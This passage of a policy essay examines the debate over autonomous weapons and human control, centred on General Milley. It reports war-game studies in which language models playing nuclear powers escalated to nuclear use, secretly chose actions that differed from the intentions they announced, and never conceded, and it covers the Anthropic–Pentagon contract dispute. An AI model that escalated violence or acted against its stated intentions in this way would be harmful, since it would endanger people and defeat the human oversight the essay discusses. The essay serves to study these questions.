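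Results from newer models have varied widely between tests. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the other's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the smaller kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of the games. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and the game's random accidents twice turned a lesser strike by GPT-5.2 into all-out war. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, which ranged up to complete surrender.

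Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behavior the most. In games without a deadline, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time and lost every match against the other models. In games with one, it used them every time and won three-quarters of its matches. This result bears most directly on Milley's case for speed, since it suggests that a model that seems restrained when it has time may not be restrained when it is about to lose. But Payne used different scenarios for the games with deadlines, so the scenarios may explain part of the change.

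The rules also encouraged escalation. Each turn, the side that escalated further gained territory in proportion to the gap, and a big enough lead won the game. A model that played well would therefore tend to escalate, even if it might advise a real president differently. Payne also had no human players for comparison, and people might have used nuclear weapons often under the same rules.

Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026), in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, instead asked eight models single multiple-choice questions, with no territory to win. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, every model recommended using nuclear weapons in less than 2 percent of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never did. GPT-5.2 took part in both studies, so much of the difference is probably due to the set-up. The models recommended a nuclear threat more often, in 8 to 22 percent of answers. When the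 researchers asked the same question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. In 24 percent, it recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, so an officer who asked only once would not know whether the model would give the same kind of answer again.

Jensen and colleagues had no human answers for comparison, so two years after the *Foreign Affairs* article, it remains unproven that AI is more prone to nuclear war than people are. Developers have since replaced all the models in these experiments with newer ones. The experiments also concern decisions that presidents and their advisers make. They support keeping people in charge of going to war, which few dispute, but they don't test whether a drone should be able to choose a tank as a target by itself.

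### The false alarm of 1983

The Soviet officer in Milley and Schmidt's example of a human check was Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel at a warning centre near Moscow. On September 26, 1983, the satellite system reported one American missile and then four more. Petrov later said that he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles and that he did not trust the new system.

Petrov could correct the machine because he knew, independently of it, what a nuclear attack would probably look like. He also had several minutes to decide a single question and was willing to reject the warning on his screen. The officers in +972's account had seconds, and whoever approved the Minab strike may have had only outdated information. Milley and Schmidt fear that in the age of AI there might be no human to double-check, but a human without Petrov's time or independent knowledge would have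 been little help even in 1983. Another officer in his position might also have decided differently.

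## Milley's position in the debate on autonomous weapons

Reports from Gaza suggest that an officer who approves a strike in 20 seconds may check almost nothing. Advocates of a treaty conclude that the law should require more of the officer, while some military thinkers conclude that armed forces should rely less on people. Milley agrees with parts of both arguments, so he is hard to assign to either side.

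### Binding limits and "meaningful human control"

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the laws of war, has asked states since 2021 to adopt new binding rules. It wants them to ban autonomous weapons that attack people, and any whose effects the user cannot adequately predict and explain. Armed forces could still use other autonomous weapons within limits on targets, time, area and situation, if a person could supervise them and switch them off. These rules would probably allow a ship's gun that shoots down missiles but not the drone sent to hunt launchers in a jammed area, because nobody could supervise the drone.

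Human Rights Watch, in *US Military’s Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), gives several reasons for a treaty. Autonomous weapons would struggle to tell civilians from combatants, partly because they miss subtle clues to what a person intends. Biased algorithms could harm some groups, such as people with disabilities, more than others. The systems are also opaque and unpredictable, so it would be difficult to hold an operator or developer accountable.

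The argument that autonomous weapons cannot reliably recognise civilians depends on how good the machines are, and frightened soldiers also misidentify civilians. Better engineering does less to answer the accountability argument. If a drone that passed all its tests kills a family for reasons nobody can reconstruct, the commander who launched it may have broken no rule. Hicks's assurance that a human is always responsible does not establish what that person would be guilty of.

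Campaigners usually call for "meaningful human control", a phrase introduced in 2013 by Article 36, a British campaign group. Article 36 argued that whoever launches an attack needs enough information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects, must start the attack by a deliberate act, and must be accountable for the result. Having a human in the loop guarantees only the deliberate act. The approvals that +972 described in Gaza would not meet Article 36's standard.

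Much of the dispute is about how many strikes one decision may cover. Suppose a commander sends twenty drones against an airfield for half an hour and lets them choose among the parked aircraft. On a permissive reading, this is a single attack that the commander controls, while a strict reading requires a person to judge each aircraft. American officials prefer the directive's flexible standard of "appropriate" judgment. Supporters of a treaty see this flexibility as the weakness because the Pentagon decides for itself what is appropriate.

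Governments have discussed these weapons for years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. In 2023 the Red Cross and the UN secretary-general asked states to conclude a binding agreement by 2026. Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reports that nearly 100 countries supported negotiating one at the convention's review conference in Geneva in November 2026. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 at the midpoint, in *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*. Under the consensus rule, these countries could not outvote the United States and the other opponents of a specific mandate for a binding ban.

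The conference ended early on November 21 with an agreement to begin drafting an "instrument" to regulate the use of lethal autonomous weapons. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the talks, called this a significant step forward. Stop Killer Robots called it disappointing and the lowest common denominator. Both descriptions are fair, because an instrument can be a treaty or a political declaration, and diplomats can now start drafting without having agreed whether the rules will be binding.

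Milley comes near this position when he says that machines have no morality and that international regimes might limit some military uses of AI, but he has not proposed a ban. In 2024 he and Schmidt recommended strict American controls, which Washington would then press other countries to copy. A treaty would bind the United States as well, and the Red Cross's version would rule out some of the weapons that Milley and Schmidt expect the country to need. It would let drones off Taiwan hunt landing craft by themselves only if someone could still supervise them. It would also bar them from attacking people, which is hard to avoid when a landing craft is full of soldiers.

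### Human decisions as a matter of military judgment

Some officers want a person to make the decision to kill but do not base their argument on a treaty. General Paul Selva, then vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs, told the Senate Armed Services Committee in July 2017 that it was not reasonable "to put robots in charge of whether or not we take a human life". He wanted to keep the ethical rules of war in place, and he feared robots that people would not know how to control. He still thought the United States should study such weapons to find and exploit their weaknesses.

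Selva's position is close to Milley's but firmer, since Milley only leans toward human control. It is also narrower, because Selva spoke of taking human life. His rule therefore leaves room for a gun that shoots at missiles by itself, a case Milley has left open.

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, objects on technical grounds. He ran Project Maven, the programme behind the targeting system used in Iran, and was the first director of the Pentagon's Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. During the Pentagon's 2026 dispute with Anthropic, he wrote that no large language model "in its current form" should be considered for a fully autonomous lethal weapon, and that it was "ludicrous even to suggest it" (Marcus, in *Retired US Air Force General Jack Shanahan on the Anthropic-Pentagon tensions*). Jensen and colleagues got inconsistent answers from language models, which gives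 his view some support, although they asked about strategy, not about choosing targets.

Shanahan's objection covers one kind of software and could stop applying as that software improves. Milley's moral reason applies to any machine, because even a perfectly reliable one would have no ethical framework in his sense. Better models alone should therefore not change his mind.

Commanders also say that people already make the decisions. In March 2026 Admiral Brad Cooper, who led American forces in the war with Iran, said that AI tools sifted vast amounts of data in seconds but that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot", according to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2026). Cooper promised more than the directive requires, so a later commander could let machines make some of those decisions without breaking the rule.

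### The case for more autonomy

Andrew Hill and Stephen Gerras, professors at the US Army War College, think that plans to keep a human in the loop of advanced military AI are unrealistic. Hill and Gerras (2024) expect "empowered military AI", meaning systems that make lethal decisions independently, and want the United States to lead in developing it. They argue that people, who tire, forget and become emotional, would delay decisions in a fast and complicated war and then take risky shortcuts that undermine the AI they are supposed to control. They quote Frank Kendall, then secretary of the Air Force: "If the human is in the loop, you will lose." Kendall accepted that a person could watch the AI, but thought that a side whose people tried to intervene would also lose.

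Hill and Gerras also expect Russia and China to build such systems whatever the United States does. Both countries have shrinking working-age populations, and machines could replace the missing recruits. Their rulers have reason to fear their own armies, and autonomous weapons would make them less dependent on soldiers. Both countries also fear that the United States will build these weapons first. Even if Russian and Chinese leaders share Western worries about letting AI kill, Hill and Gerras think competition will probably outweigh those worries.

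They doubt that arms control can stop these systems, but think it could prevent a costly arms race and the spread of versions with no safety controls. Moral objections have a "dismal record" of limiting weapons, they write, and governments do better at controlling a weapon that both sides already have, so they conclude that the United States needs the weapons to have a say in arms control talks.

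The Geneva convention's members provided a counterexample in 1995, when they banned blinding laser weapons before any army was known to have used them in battle. Those lasers were not expected to give a decisive advantage, but Hill and Gerras think empowered AI would, so the precedent may not apply to AI.

Their proposal for testing is good but limited. AI would have to beat the best human experts in simulations of complex and uncertain battles. They admit that AI might fail, and that finding out could take decades and hundreds of billions of dollars, which is hard to reconcile with their claim that AI will inevitably surpass human decision-making in war. It is also easier to tell from a simulation who won than whether a machine would recognise a soldier trying to surrender.

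Milley shares Hill and Gerras's urgency and their suspicion that adversaries will accept fewer restraints. Like them, he and Schmidt wanted the United States to build the weapons and pursue talks at the same time. Milley differs from Hill and Gerras on morality. They say that ethical concerns should not limit the development of this AI, while he has put the human ethical framework before everything else. He has not answered Kendall, whose claim, if true, would force him to choose between his leaning and his argument for speed.

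In an August 2024 NPR interview about their article, Schmidt went further than Milley. "Why would you ever want your weapon to be tied to a person?" he asked, according to KSJD's transcript. He would keep the person on the ground and put an automated weapon in a drone, which he expected to be more precise, cheaper and less harmful to bystanders. He worried that this would lower the cost of war, but thought somebody would invent the technology anyway and preferred that it happen on American terms.

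Schmidt's argument treats two separate steps as one. A remotely piloted drone protects the pilot by keeping them on the ground, and a person still decides when to fire. Automating that decision is a further step and needs its own defence. Schmidt's example includes this step, with drones that would see the muzzle flash of a Hamas weapon and "immediately destroy it". A flash shows where a shot came from, but not who else is in the room. Such drones would also attack people, so under the directive they would need both senior reviews.

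Milley neither endorsed nor disputed this part of the conversation. When he said "Agree, Mary Louise, with Eric", he was answering Schmidt's complaint about procurement, so the remark is not evidence that he supports automated killing.

General Dan Caine, the present chairman of the Joint Chiefs, talks about the technology much as Milley did. In April 2026 he said autonomous weapons will be a "key and essential part of everything we do" (Defense One, *Autonomous weapons will be 'key part' of US warfare*, 2026). He also said the armed forces were thinking hard about how to use autonomy in drones and in command and control, and that the government had to write better contracts. In September he warned that autonomous systems would hunt military formations and that technology was changing the character of war (Stassis, *US military must adapt as formations will be 'hunted' by autonomous systems*,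 2026).

Caine's language is firmer than Milley's was in 2020, though by 2024 Milley was predicting much the same. Neither man says in his forecast who should approve an attack.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 Anthropic tried to enforce a limit on autonomous weapons by contract. It had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited two uses of Claude, "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to the court opinion summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). On February 24 Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's new "any lawful use" clause. Amodei refused on February 26.

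The next day Hegseth ordered that Anthropic be labelled a "supply chain risk", and President Trump said he was ordering all federal agencies to stop using Claude. Human Rights Watch noted that OpenAI, a competitor, soon agreed to "any lawful use". In early March the Pentagon made the designation formal and ordered its offices to remove the company's products within 180 days.

Human Rights Watch saw this as a clear sign that the Pentagon was unlikely to uphold meaningful safeguards. It added that a Pentagon memo of January 2026 had apparently removed the requirement of appropriate human judgment. That claim about the memo seems too strong, since in June the president ordered an update of the directive containing the requirement, and Arms Control Today still described the requirement as established policy that summer. But the dispute does show that a supplier that accepts a lawful-use clause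 accepts whatever autonomous weapons the Pentagon approves, because no American law requires a person to approve each attack.

The Pentagon has a serious argument too. Voters can remove a government but not the head of a software company, and a commander needs to know that a tool will work in combat. The judges who sided with the Pentagon wrote that it reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it performing tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). That is a good reason to buy from another company, but a weaker reason for a designation that also bars contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

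Twenty-two former senior military officials, some of them former secretaries of the Army, Navy or Air Force, made a similar objection in a brief supporting Anthropic. They called Hegseth's actions "retribution" against a company that had displeased the leadership, and warned that suddenly removing a widely used technology could put soldiers at risk during operations. The passages Newsday reported are about the rule of law and military planning, so a signature is not evidence of a view on autonomous weapons. Newsday names only two of the signatories, former CIA director Michael Hayden and retired Coast Guard admiral Thad Allen, so its report doesn't show whether Milley signed.

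Microsoft also supported Anthropic in court, saying that nobody should use American AI to "start a war without human control". This limit is narrower than Anthropic's because it doesn't cover a drone that picks out a tank by itself in a war that has already started.

Anthropic sued in two courts, which have reached opposite results on two separate designations. A federal judge in San Francisco temporarily blocked the designation and the government-wide ban in late March. In August the court found the designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. The D.C. Circuit appeals court ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on September 25. That case concerned a different legal power, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases, and the decision lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude.

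On October 13 Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its decision, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was pending on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably rehear the case, because it had reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

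The courts are deciding how the government may treat a supplier, and a win for either side would not settle whether a machine may choose whom to kill. Milley has made no known statement on the dispute. His leaning toward keeping humans in the loop would fit Anthropic's limit on weapons, but his impatience with slow procurement would fit the Pentagon's demand for fewer conditions, so his earlier remarks do not show which side he would take.

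### Proposals in Congress

Only Congress could turn the Pentagon's policy into a rule that a secretary of defense cannot rewrite. In June 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee approved language on autonomous weapons as part of the annual defence bill, the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal year 2027. The language largely follows a bill by the Democratic senators Jack Reed and Chris Coons and includes substantial parts of another by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. The committee's Republican majority accepted the language into the bill's basic text.

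The bill would write the standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" and the senior reviews into law. It would also add detail that the standard has lacked, according to Arms Control Today. Weapons would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or stop them, and record which targets they selected and why. The Pentagon would have to collect reports of failures and near misses. These records could help with accountability, because investigators could at least reconstruct what a weapon had done. The Pentagon's operational testing office would check that the systems work against adaptive enemies, but the Pentagon's budget request would cut that office's funding by two-thirds.

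The bill's only flat prohibition is on using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. The bill does not bar the use of AI to help choose nuclear targets, which Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed to ban in a separate bill.

O'Shaughnessy and Oyer wrote that Kelly's provision would block the elimination of human involvement in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. That is true only in a broad sense, because the provision describes a person on the loop. Commanders would have to be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility", and operators would need a way to supervise and intervene. The hard case is again the drone in a jammed area. If "allow for supervision" means supervision throughout the attack, the bill would forbid that drone. If it means only that the design permits supervision when the radio works, the drone could fly with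 nobody watching. The Pentagon's lawyers would presumably favour the looser reading.

The committee's position is the closest in this debate to what Milley has supported. The committee asks for human judgment while urging the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology, and Milley and Schmidt similarly wanted more AI, under human command. However, Milley has not publicly commented on the bill, and it would not require a human in the loop, the approach he leans toward.

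The committee sent the bill to the full Senate by 18 votes to 9. Kelly voted against it even though it contained his provision, citing its $1.15 trillion price and the lack of transparency over the war with Iran. The House Armed Services Committee had approved its version on June 4, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026). That version included the extension of the directive to mission planning. The House and Senate have to agree on one text before the president can sign it. On October 22 the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging lawmakers in *Congress Should Put Commonsense Guardrails on Military Use of AI* to include strong safeguards. It is unconfirmed whether Congress has since passed a final bill, or whether that bill includes the Senate's language on human judgment.
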